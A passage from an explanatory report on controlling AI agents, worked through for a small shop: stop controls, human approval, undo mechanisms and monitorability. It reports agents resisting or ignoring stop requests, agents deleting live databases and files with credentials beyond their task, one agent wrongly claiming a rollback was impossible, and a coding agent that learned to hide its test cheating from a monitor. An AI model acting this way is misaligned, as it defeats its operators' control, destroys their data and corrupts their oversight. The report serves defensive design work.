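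A model that has learned to finish tasks despite obstacles may treat the script as one more obstacle, and some instructions were ambiguous about which goal came first, so these results don't show that the models want to survive. For the shop, the explanation matters less than the behaviour, because a deletion continues either way. Good results are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a model may recognise that it is being tested.

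The shop should therefore run two tests on a copy of its systems. In the first, it stops its real agent in the middle of 300 varied tasks and looks for any attempt to continue or interfere with the stop. If it finds none, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the agent would resist in fewer than 1% of similar cases. In the second, it replaces the agent with a simple program that ignores every request to stop and keeps sending commands with all the agent's credentials. The database and the payment service should refuse every command that arrives after the time allowed for stopping.

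## Human approval before consequential actions

A stop control can do little about a refund, because a single call completes it. For such actions, the shop can make the agent wait until a person approves. The person can then decide before any harm begins, without having to act faster than the agent. The drawback is that nearly every request will be harmless, which makes it hard for people to keep reading them carefully.

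### When to ask

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, gives four triggers for requiring approval.

| Trigger | IMDA's examples | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Editing sensitive data, final decisions in medicine or law, actions that may create liability | The agent wants to reject a claim about a heater that caught fire. |
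| Irreversibility | Permanently deleting data, sending messages, making payments | The agent wants to pay a refund. |
| Unusual behaviour | Using a database outside the agent's work, or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median | The agent wants to pay one customer a fifth refund in a month. |
| Limits set by the user | Purchases above an amount the user chose | A business customer wants to confirm every change to its delivery address. |

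If the irreversibility trigger covers every sent message, an agent that emails each customer it serves would need 1,000 approvals a day for emails alone. The shop can exempt routine emails, because a second email corrects most mistakes in the first. The trigger for unusual behaviour relies on a monitor to recognise that behaviour, so the monitor's false alarms also produce approval requests.

Like the agent's other limits, these triggers need to be enforced outside the model. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. The shop's payment service should therefore refuse any refund without a recorded approval for that exact amount and card. If nobody is available to approve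 a refund, it should wait, as IMDA recommends.

### Forms of approval

In the simplest form of human approval, an employee approves, edits or rejects a single action, for instance by correcting a $500 refund to $50. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends distinguishing between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. Otherwise, an agent told not to refund a stranger's card might offer the stranger store credit instead.

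An employee can also approve a plan, which covers many calls at once. But *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites a study of almost 17,000 runs in which coding agents frequently departed from their plans. Approving a plan is therefore much more useful if software holds the agent to it, as CaMeL's interpreter does. People may also read plans too quickly. Six of the ten software practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed skimmed plans, limited their time on them or simply approved them. In a later test with 16 developers, plans with separate, editable parts gave people a greater sense of control but took longer to review.

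A person watching the agent live can intervene without approving each action, if the agent works slowly enough. In a batch review, the agent collects the day's refunds and an employee reviews them all at once. This makes patterns easier to see, such as five refunds to the same card, but customers wait longer for their money. The agent must hold the payments until the review ends. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes asking about an irreversible action after taking it as "notification rather than control".

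Many products combine several forms of approval. IMDA describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent. By default, CodeBuddy reads files without asking. One approval to edit files lasts for a session, and an approval to run a command can last permanently. If a command looks suspicious, the software can ask again even if the user has approved similar ones.

### The workload

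If employees spent ten seconds reviewing each of the shop agent's 20,000 daily tool calls, the reviews would take about 56 hours a day, which is full-time work for seven people. Approving only the 20 irreversible actions, at two minutes each, would take 40 minutes.

Even 40 minutes of approvals a day may be too much for small refunds. The agent gets an irreversible action wrong about once in 50 days. Over that time, the employee spends 33 hours on approvals and, even if they catch every mistake, usually saves the shop only $50. The refund cap already limits this kind of loss at almost no cost.

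Approval is more useful where a single mistake can do serious harm. The shop could require it for closing an account and for refunds above $200. If two of the 20 daily actions need approval, reviewing them takes four minutes a day. Dishonest customers may learn the threshold and ask for $199, so an employee should also check a random sample of the smaller refunds.

### Whether people catch bad requests

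Reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it enough. They are also prone to approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar requests.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest test so far. Auto mode replaces most approval requests in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with an automated check. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic's totals break down as follows.

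| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the automated check caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught only to 89.6%. If their misses had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check missed, but they caught only six. These commands were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

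Fatigue explains only part of the result, because testers caught only about 17% of the commands even early in a session. That rate fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A shop employee with 20 requests a day would avoid the worst of this decline.

Anthropic published these figures to justify a change to its own product. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and people who do may be more careful. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

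People did much better in Yan's experiment, where 113 participants without a software background supervised a simulated assistant for a day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. Participants who had to approve or reject every action blocked 60% of these. The requests described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the requests deserved refusal. Both features probably helped, but only one in 1,000 requests in the shop is bad.

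A second group in the experiment set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked only 40% of excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed those decisions, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Yan added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, which makes the comparison somewhat weaker.

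Knowing about the risks does not seem to make people check more. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% did so, compared with 43% of the others. These results are self-reported and don't show that awareness causes carelessness, but they give little support for relying on warnings.

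Reviewers can also miss a problem despite making an effort. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but never produced the evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. They found far more defects on some tasks than on others but were about equally confident on all of them, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to the quality of the review.

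### How experienced users supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions gave the agent full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

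Anthropic concludes that experienced users shift from approving each step to stepping in when needed. This is plausible, but the data do not show whether they interrupt at the right moments. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users at the start.

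Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, the shop would need over five hours a day to approve its 160 irreversible calls. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are harder to spot. These figures are estimates, because Anthropic's model Claude classified the calls without access to any checks that customers made afterwards.

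The agent can partly make up for this by asking for help. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The shop should not rely on such questions, though, because an agent that is confidently wrong will not ask.

### What makes approval meaningful

Like a monitor, an employee approving an action needs evidence that does not come from the agent. For a refund, the approval screen should show the customer's message next to the shop's records of the order, the price paid, the card and earlier refunds.

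The screen should also show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files. The shop's database can calculate the effect before it runs a deletion. An employee who reads "this will delete 4,000 customer records" doesn't need to understand the command. It also helps to explain complex commands in plain language, as CodeBuddy does. But if the same model writes the command and the explanation, both may be wrong in the same way.

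The employee also needs enough time to check each action. When Yan's participants had to approve every action, they spent about eight seconds on each, which is too little time to compare a refund with an order. A manager who rewards employees for clearing requests quickly discourages them from checking.

An employee must be able to refuse without a supervisor's consent, and the refusal must stop the action. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests requiring a written reason before an employee approves or rejects. If the shop required a reason only for refusals, approving would be easier than refusing.

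Finally, the shop has to measure how well its reviewers do. IMDA suggests tracking how often they reject or change an action and how quickly they respond, since few rejections and fast responses may indicate rubber-stamping. But even a perfect reviewer would reject only one in 1,000 of the shop's requests, so a low rejection rate alone is weak evidence of rubber-stamping.

Planted cases are more informative, as they are for monitors. Suppose the shop adds one false request a day, such as a refund to a card that does not belong to the customer, and the payment service blocks it if an employee approves it. If employees catch 85 of 100 such requests, their true detection rate for mistakes of this kind is probably between 77% and 91%. Employees also see a bad request every day instead of once in 50 days, which gives them a reason to keep looking. The shop should vary the planted mistakes so that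 employees do not learn to recognise the test.

### Relaxing approval as the agent proves itself

Under graduated autonomy, the owner requires fewer approvals as an agent builds up a good record. This lets people concentrate on the actions where a mistake would do the most harm, and customers get their refunds sooner. The owner can also base the decision to relax approvals on evidence from real work instead of a guess made before launch.

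However, the record depends on the reviewers who produced it. If they find no mistakes in *n* actions and their detection rate is *d*, the rule of three gives 95% confidence only that

true error rate < 3 / (*n* × *d*).

The shop's agent needs 150 days to take 3,000 irreversible actions. If reviewers caught every mistake, a clean record over that period would show an error rate below one in 1,000. If they catch 85% of mistakes, that limit rises to one in 850, and if they catch only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, it rises to one in 136. Customers will report some of the missed mistakes, but few will complain about a refund that is too large.

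The main objection to graduated autonomy is that people pay less attention to a system with a good record. One practitioner interviewed by Felder and colleagues said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and did not use more safeguards to compensate.

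This is a good reason neither to relax approval informally nor to keep every approval in place. As the agent improves, reviewers who see only good requests will probably pay less attention, and the shop will keep relying on a check that has stopped working. It is safer to remove some approvals openly and replace them with other limits. In over half of the same survey's responses about what would justify more autonomy, developers asked for agents whose actions are bounded, observable or reversible, so a good record alone did not satisfy them.

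The shop could let small refunds go through without prior approval, up to the daily cap, and have an employee check one in ten afterwards. It should keep requiring approval to close accounts however good the record becomes, because 3,000 correct refunds are little evidence that the system will close accounts correctly. When the supplier changes the model, the shop should restore the old approvals until the new model has its own record.

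## Reversibility: undoing what the system has done

Some wrong actions will get past every limit, monitor and reviewer, and the damage then depends on how much the shop can undo. The shop has to prepare for this in advance, because it can't restore a record without a copy.

### Restoring an effect or compensating for it

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly: there is a full record of the earlier state, whoever runs the agent can write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. If any condition fails, a compensating action may still offset most of the harm.

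| Class | In the shop |
|---|---|
| Exactly restorable | The agent overwrites a phone number. The database kept the old one, and nobody has called the new one. |
| Compensable | The agent refunds the wrong customer. The shop charges the money back and apologises. |
| Neither | The agent emails one customer's home address to another. Deleting the email doesn't make its reader forget it. |

The shop counts refunds among its 20 irreversible actions a day because it can't rely on charging the customer again as compensation. The customer may have closed the card or may dispute the charge.

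Waghmare and Sufi gave draft labels to 536 tools that agents can call through MCP, a common way of connecting agents to software. Of these, 333 change nothing. They labelled 31 of the other 203 exactly restorable and put 115 in the strictest class, which includes any tool that deliberately sends content to outsiders. Sufi later reviewed a sample of 150 tools, including all 31, and called only two exactly restorable. His review is weak evidence because he mostly approved ratings that an AI system had suggested, but it suggests that exact restoration is rarer than the draft labels implied.

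Sorting actions this way may not reduce the number of approvals. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs. A gate based on their classes, with an extra rule against leaking data, would have produced 1,904 approval requests, compared with 1,895 if approval were required before every action that changes something.

### How the class changes after the action

Suppose the agent overwrites a delivery address with a wrong one. The shop can restore the old address exactly until someone uses the new one. Once the warehouse sends a parcel to the wrong house, the shop can only compensate by sending another, which won't help much if the parcel held a present for a birthday the next day.

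Other people's later work also complicates recovery. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways to undo an agent's edit to a text file after someone else had changed the file too. The first restored the saved file, which erased the other person's work. The second restored it only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third compared the saved version with the current one and merged them. It kept both people's work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve.

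In a similar database test, removing a table the agent had created also erased a row someone had added since. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check against that earlier state would have passed despite the lost row.

### Snapshots, versions and trial runs

A snapshot is a copy of the whole state at one moment. To use one safely, the shop's software would:

1. save the snapshot where the agent's credentials cannot reach it, and confirm that it exists before the agent acts
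2. work out from the log what the agent changed
3. restore only those items, and flag any that someone has changed since.

Versioning saves the old copy of each file or record whenever it changes, so an employee can restore one record without touching the rest. Many databases also log every change, which lets the shop restore last night's snapshot and replay the day's changes up to just before the deletion.

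A trial run shows what an action would do before it becomes permanent. If an agent is meant to delete one customer, the database can run the delete command inside a transaction and count the customers affected. It keeps the result if the count is one and otherwise cancels the transaction, which leaves the data unchanged.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea from one command to a whole task. The system makes the agent's local changes in a working copy, holds its emails and other outside actions in an outbox, and then checks the task as a whole. If the check fails, Cordon discards the working copy and sends nothing. For example, an agent investigating an outage might read a log that contains a password, summarise the log and post the summary to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable, and the leak shows up only when Cordon traces the summary back to the log.

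In a test of 45 risky workflows, ordinary execution let a violation through in all 45, methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. In a separate test, Cordon's median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds. By the rule of three, 45 successes out of 45 are still compatible with missing up to about 7% of similar cases. Holding a message in an outbox is also little use when the agent needs the reply to continue, and once Cordon releases an action, it can only help compensate for that action's effects.

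### Sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem dealt with long database jobs in their 1987 paper *Sagas*. A single transaction that lasts for hours can block everyone else who needs the same records. They proposed splitting the job into short transactions *T₁* to *Tₙ*, and writing a compensating transaction *C* for each step that might need one. If the job fails after step *j*, the system runs the compensations in reverse order:

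*T₁*, *T₂*, …, *Tⱼ*, *Cⱼ*, …, *C₂*, *C₁*.

Suppose the shop agent is replacing a broken kettle with a cheaper model. It reserves the new kettle, refunds the $10 difference and then tries to book a courier, but none is available. The software charges the $10 back and then releases the kettle. Other people can see the results of each step before the saga ends, so another customer may already have seen "out of stock" and gone elsewhere.

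*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that compensation "can itself fail". If each of three compensations works 95% of the time, independently, all three work only about 86% of the time. The shop should therefore leave any step it cannot compensate, such as the email to the customer, until last, after the others have succeeded.

Several research systems have adapted sagas to language agents. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM writes the compensating actions while planning the job and runs them in reverse order if something fails. Because a language model writes these actions, they may repeat any misunderstanding in the plan. STRATUS records each executed action on a stack so that a separate undo agent can reverse it. Before allowing a call, POLAR's own system looks for a sequence of actions that would undo it. Waghmare and Sufi report that the system rejects calls that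 score too low for reversibility.

### Delays and deletions that first only hide

The simplest way to make an action reversible is to delay it. For deletions, the software can hide the data immediately and destroy it later, which engineers call soft deletion. Railway, the cloud provider that hosted PocketOS's database, had such a system before the incident. Abdelwahab describes how Railway deletes a volume, a unit of storage, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*.

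1. The system marks the volume for deletion in 48 hours.
2. It emails the administrators.
3. It waits for someone to cancel, or for the time to run out.
4. If someone cancels, it removes the mark and restores the volume. Otherwise it destroys the data.

The delay was optional, though. In the simplified code that Abdelwahab published, a request that didn't specify a delay, or that lacked certain details such as the user, led to immediate destruction. It would be safer to delay destruction by default and to require a separate permission, which no agent holds, for immediate destruction. Soft deletion also keeps personal data for longer, which can conflict with a customer's legal right to have it erased.

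### Rolling back the agent's memory

*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the state of the world from the agent's own state (its context and beliefs) because the two roll back differently. If the shop restores only the database, the agent may continue as if the deletion had succeeded. If it rolls only the agent's memory back to before a refund, the agent may pay the refund again.

*AgentRewind* (2026) returns the agent's context and environment to the same checkpoint but keeps information from the earlier attempt so that the agent can try something else. This works when software can copy the environment. For effects outside that environment, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback as returning to a checkpoint and compensating for every effect since then, where compensation is available.

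The shop can prevent double payment by basing each refund's number on the order and the item. The payment service then rejects a second refund with the same number, even if the agent has no memory of the first. If a hidden instruction caused the problem, the shop must return to a checkpoint from before the agent read that instruction. Carrying over the agent's notes from the failed attempt could bring the instruction back.

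### The PocketOS deletion

The best accounts of the PocketOS deletion come from the two companies involved, and they disagree in places. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* before he knew that the data would be recovered. In his account, the coding agent was working in a staging environment, a separate setup for testing, on Friday 24 April 2026. It found a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a Railway volume. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web domains, but it also worked for deleting the live database.

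The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That fits what happened, though it is only the agent's own account.

Crane complained that every Railway token gave full access. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens limited to one project or environment, but admits that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging would have stopped the deletion.

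The 48-hour delay would have helped too, but it covered only deletions through Railway's website. The agent used the programming interface, which deleted volumes immediately. Another customer had lost a volume this way on 13 April. In the Railway forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, an employee told that customer that the deletion was permanent and the recovery window didn't apply.

Crane believed the backups were gone because Railway stored them in the same volume, and Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion had spread to the backups and made them look unavailable on the website. Railway also kept separate disaster backups at another site, and recovered all the data.

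By then, PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, car rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On Sunday he announced that Railway's chief executive had restored the data within 30 minutes of getting involved (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). The recovery itself was quick, but PocketOS could not do it alone and waited more than a day for someone who could. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface and to the backups.

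### Other deletions in 2025 and 2026

Recovery in other incidents also depended mostly on where the surviving copy was. Prisma's *stop your ai agent dropping your database* mentions an agent that wiped a live database in July 2025 during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. The agent was from the coding service Replit and was working for the investor Jason Lemkin. It told him that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked, so the first report of the loss was too pessimistic, as it had been at PocketOS.

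In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and wiped it. Backups saved only part of the data (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*). In November, Claude deleted a year of lecture notes and a current syllabus belonging to William Baude, a law professor who had asked it to renumber some pages. He recovered everything from Dropbox's version history, which Claude could not reach (Cross, 2026, *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*).

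Cross also describes an unverified case from September in which Claude Code deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds. The developer had told it to change only a test copy, but a link between folders led back to the originals. The agent reportedly also wiped the version history stored with the files, so the developer could not have used it to restore them.

### How much the shop can recover

If the shop backs up its database once a day, restoring a backup can lose the records of up to 1,000 tasks. On average,

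tasks lost = tasks per day × days between backups / 2,

which is 500 for daily backups and about 21 for hourly ones. If nothing else stopped the agent's wrongful deletions, of which it starts 3.65 a year, daily backups would lose the records of about 1,800 tasks a year and hourly backups about 76. Replaying a log of changes could reduce either figure almost to zero.

This assumes that someone notices the deletion at once. If it takes three days, restoring the last good backup also throws away the valid changes from another 3,000 tasks. The shop should instead load the backup onto a separate computer and copy over only the missing records. It must also keep backups for longer than a deletion can go unnoticed. A customer may not look for her warranty until her boiler breaks, and by then the shop will have deleted any backup it keeps for only a week.

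The shop's other safeguards let through about one wrongful deletion in 30 years. If a backup works nine times in ten and shares no weakness with those safeguards, a permanent loss should happen about once in 300 years. If the agent's credential can also delete the backups, a permanent loss may still happen about once in 30 years. The shop also has to test its backups. Thirty successful test restorations in a row would show with 95% confidence that restoration fails less than one time in ten.

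For refunds, the shop can have the payment service wait 24 hours before sending the money. Suppose 18 of the 20 irreversible actions a day are refunds. An employee can now cancel any of these for a day, which leaves only two actions that are irreversible from the start. With a daily cap, the largest loss from bad refunds becomes

loss = cap per day × (days until someone notices − days on hold),

or nothing if someone notices before the hold ends. With a $2,000 cap and three days to notice, the hold reduces the loss from $6,000 to $4,000. If the shop notices within a day, it loses nothing.

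The hold helps much less with isolated mistakes. At one error in 1,000, wrong refunds cost the shop about $330 a year. The hold would save part of that, but it would make about 6,600 customers a year wait an extra day for their money. The shop might reasonably hold only large refunds, or start the hold only when the day's total looks unusual.

### Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation

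All of these methods require people to decide in advance what they may want to undo. Some researchers have instead tried to train agents to avoid side effects that nobody listed, by subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward.

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which penalises an agent for making other states harder to reach. Let *R*(*x*, *s*) measure how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *s*, from 0 if it is impossible to 1 if it is certain. With *N* possible states,

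penalty = (1/*N*) × Σₛ max(0, *R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(current, *s*)).

The baseline is usually the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The agent's total reward is its task reward minus β times the penalty, where β sets how cautious it should be.

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli published in 2020, replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals. *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is how well the agent could pursue goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing:

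penalty = Σᵢ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)| / Σᵢ *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅).

Suppose a customer's record holds an old and a new address, and the agent has to remove the old one. Each address can be present or absent, so the record has four possible states. The agent can delete an address but cannot recreate it. The second measure uses two auxiliary goals, having the old address on file and having the new one on file, each worth 1 if the agent can achieve it.

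| Action | States still in reach | Relative reachability penalty | Attainable utility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the old address so that the agent can bring it back | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete the old address | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Delete both addresses | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

Hiding scores best under both measures, and deleting two addresses scores worse than deleting one. A penalty based only on whether the agent can return to its starting point would be the same for both deletions. The agent's choice also depends on the penalty's weight, β. If the task is worth 1 and β is 1, deleting the old address earns 0.5 under relative reachability. If β is 3, it earns −0.5, and an agent that cannot hide addresses will do nothing.

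The measures differ when an action increases the agent's abilities, as disabling its stop button would. Relative reachability penalises only losses, while attainable utility preservation penalises changes in either direction.

### Where the measures fail

The choice of baseline causes many of the problems. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes by other people, such as a customer editing her own record. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The robot then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the robot had never acted.

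Comparing each action with doing nothing at the same step removes this incentive. But after a wrongful deletion, doing nothing leaves the records missing, so relative reachability gives the agent no credit for restoring them. Attainable utility preservation can even penalise the repair, because it changes what the agent can do.

Relative reachability is also impractical for large systems. A system with 10,000 customer records, each present or missing, has at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states. Attainable utility preservation scales better. In a second 2020 paper, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested it in SafeLife, a game in which an agent can easily disrupt patterns of living cells. With a single randomly generated auxiliary goal, the agent still completed its tasks and avoided many side effects.

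Both measures concern what the agent can do, which may have little to do with what people lose. An email that reveals a customer's address to a stranger hardly changes the agent's options, so its penalty could be close to zero. This may be one reason recent tools for language agents take a more direct approach. Waghmare and Sufi cite relative reachability as a precedent, but they put such a disclosure in the strictest class regardless of how it affects the agent's options.

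## Conflicts between the principles and their cost in performance

An extra backup protects the shop from a wrongful deletion, but it is also another copy of every customer's address that someone could steal. Many safeguards have side effects like this. Qi and colleagues note that better memory can make an agent more effective but increases the risk to privacy. They also warn that explanations meant to help auditors can make people trust an agent too much if the explanations are unfaithful. Other safeguards reduce speed or accuracy, and some interfere with each other.

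### Cruise: a fallback that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what the taxi did next from the investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph. Its software wrongly registers a side impact. |
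| 0.23 | A front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop with her underneath. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her along the road. |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see that it is already moving. |
| 5.8 | The software detects a slipping wheel and begins to stop the taxi. |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good, about 20 feet further on. |

The taxi was pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition. Leaving the traffic lane after a minor bump is usually sensible, but here it made the injuries much worse. The investigators found no broken hardware or software. Cruise then recalled 950 vehicles and told NHTSA that its software could make a car pull over "instead of remaining stationary" when pulling over was the wrong response.

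The taxi stood still for about a twentieth of a second, so nobody had time to look. Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote staff after any collision. He suggests that Cruise may have left this out because it had been harshly criticized for stranded taxis blocking traffic. His explanation of the motive is a guess, but a longer wait does give a person more time to check while keeping the road blocked for longer.

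Cruise faced the same conflict over its whole fleet. It kept the other taxis running, and its chief executive justified this by calling the crash an "extremely rare event". Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits. Cruise said one of the department's stated reasons was that the company had not disclosed the dragging when they met the morning after the crash.

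### San Francisco's power cut: cars that waited for permission

Waiting for a person can also do harm, especially when many cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Their requests produced a backlog, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

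SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 cars stalled and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, describes Waymo's data as nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, so SFCTA's figure may count some cars more than once. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters going to two fires, including the substation fire.

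Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally get five. If a power cut raises demand to 40 requests a minute, 600 cars are waiting after half an hour, and the next car to ask waits 30 minutes. On an ordinary day, the same staff would seem four times as large as necessary. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, adds that some of the cars were blocking each other, and that this is hard to untangle if the system treats each car as independent.

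In Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*, the engineering professor William Riggs argues that the jams could have been resolved if the cars had not needed this extra layer of confirmation. Waymo can now tell its cars about a regional power cut so that they cross dark junctions without requesting confirmation. This should prevent the backlog, but it also removes a check when road conditions are unusual. Waymo's cars can misjudge such conditions, as they did with closed freeway lanes in 2026.

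Cruise's taxi should have stayed where it was and many of Waymo's cars should have moved, so no single safe state would have suited both. Designers need a safe state for each kind of situation and a way for the car to tell the situations apart. If the car can't tell, it needs a default, and the designers have to decide whether wrongly staying or wrongly moving is worse.

### Resisting attackers while accepting correction

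Training an agent to ignore instructions that appear partway through a task helps protect it from prompt injection, but it may also make the agent ignore an employee who types "stop, wrong customer" into the same conversation.

Software that makes the agent more reliable can also make it harder to stop. Many operators run a program that restarts an agent within seconds of a crash. If an employee stops the agent but forgets to stop the restart program, the agent will soon be running again. Running several copies of the agent keeps the service available when one fails, but an employee has to find and stop every copy to shut the agent down.

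The shop can avoid most of this conflict by sending every correction through its separate stop program. Legitimate corrections then never arrive by email, so the shop can train the model to ignore every instruction it finds in emails.

The stop program then becomes a target. In 2017, attackers got into the emergency shutdown controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, using malware, later named Triton, that let them reprogram the controllers. The attack was discovered because some of the controllers detected an error and shut the plant down.

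An attacker may also want the system to stop. In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco disabled driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Someone who wanted to hurt the shop could press its stop button on the busiest day of the year, when replacing the agent would take far more than the usual 12 or 13 people.

Requiring two employees to press the button together would make this harder, but it would also slow down every genuine stop. Letting any employee stop the agent, but requiring a second person to restart it or change the stop program, is probably better. The shop loses some working hours to a false stop, but everybody notices it, whereas a disabled stop control may go unnoticed until someone needs to stop a deletion.

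### The cost of readable reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning is slower and costs more to run. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a smaller model reasoning at length could match a larger one reasoning briefly and be easier to monitor, but that it needed more computation. The paper calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax".

Suppose fuller traces cost the shop an extra 2 cents per task, or $20 a day. Only one task a day is worth stopping, so the shop pays $20 for a better view of each failure. That is good value if the trace exposes a hidden instruction that would otherwise have worked for weeks, but poor value if the failure is a $50 refund that would have shown up in the payment records anyway.

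Performance and monitorability sometimes improve together. Xiong and colleagues tracked both during training and found that their relationship varied with the model and the subject. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, monitorability tended to rise with performance in mathematics but often fell as performance rose in other subjects. In a model with four billion, the two moved in opposite directions in mathematics and together in programming. Training on instruction-following alone produced some of the largest early gains in monitorability but was the main exception to the general rise in performance. Letting the models reason for longer during training sometimes improved performance while limiting the gains in monitorability. Both models are very small by current standards, so the pattern may differ in the models a business would use.

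Training against a monitor is more dangerous. If a developer penalises a model whenever the monitor finds a bad intention in its trace, the model can avoid the penalty by behaving well or by leaving the intention out of the trace. Baker and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in 2025 on a coding agent that had learned to cheat on its tasks. After enough training against the monitor, the agent still cheated often, but its traces no longer revealed it. Xiong and colleagues cite this study and several others as evidence that such training can make traces less informative.

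The developer therefore has to choose between using a monitor's output as a training signal and relying on it afterwards. A developer who keeps the monitor out of training gives up an easy way to suppress visible misbehaviour, but can still use the alarms to find the cause, such as a badly written test that rewards cheating, and fix it.

### The cost of isolation

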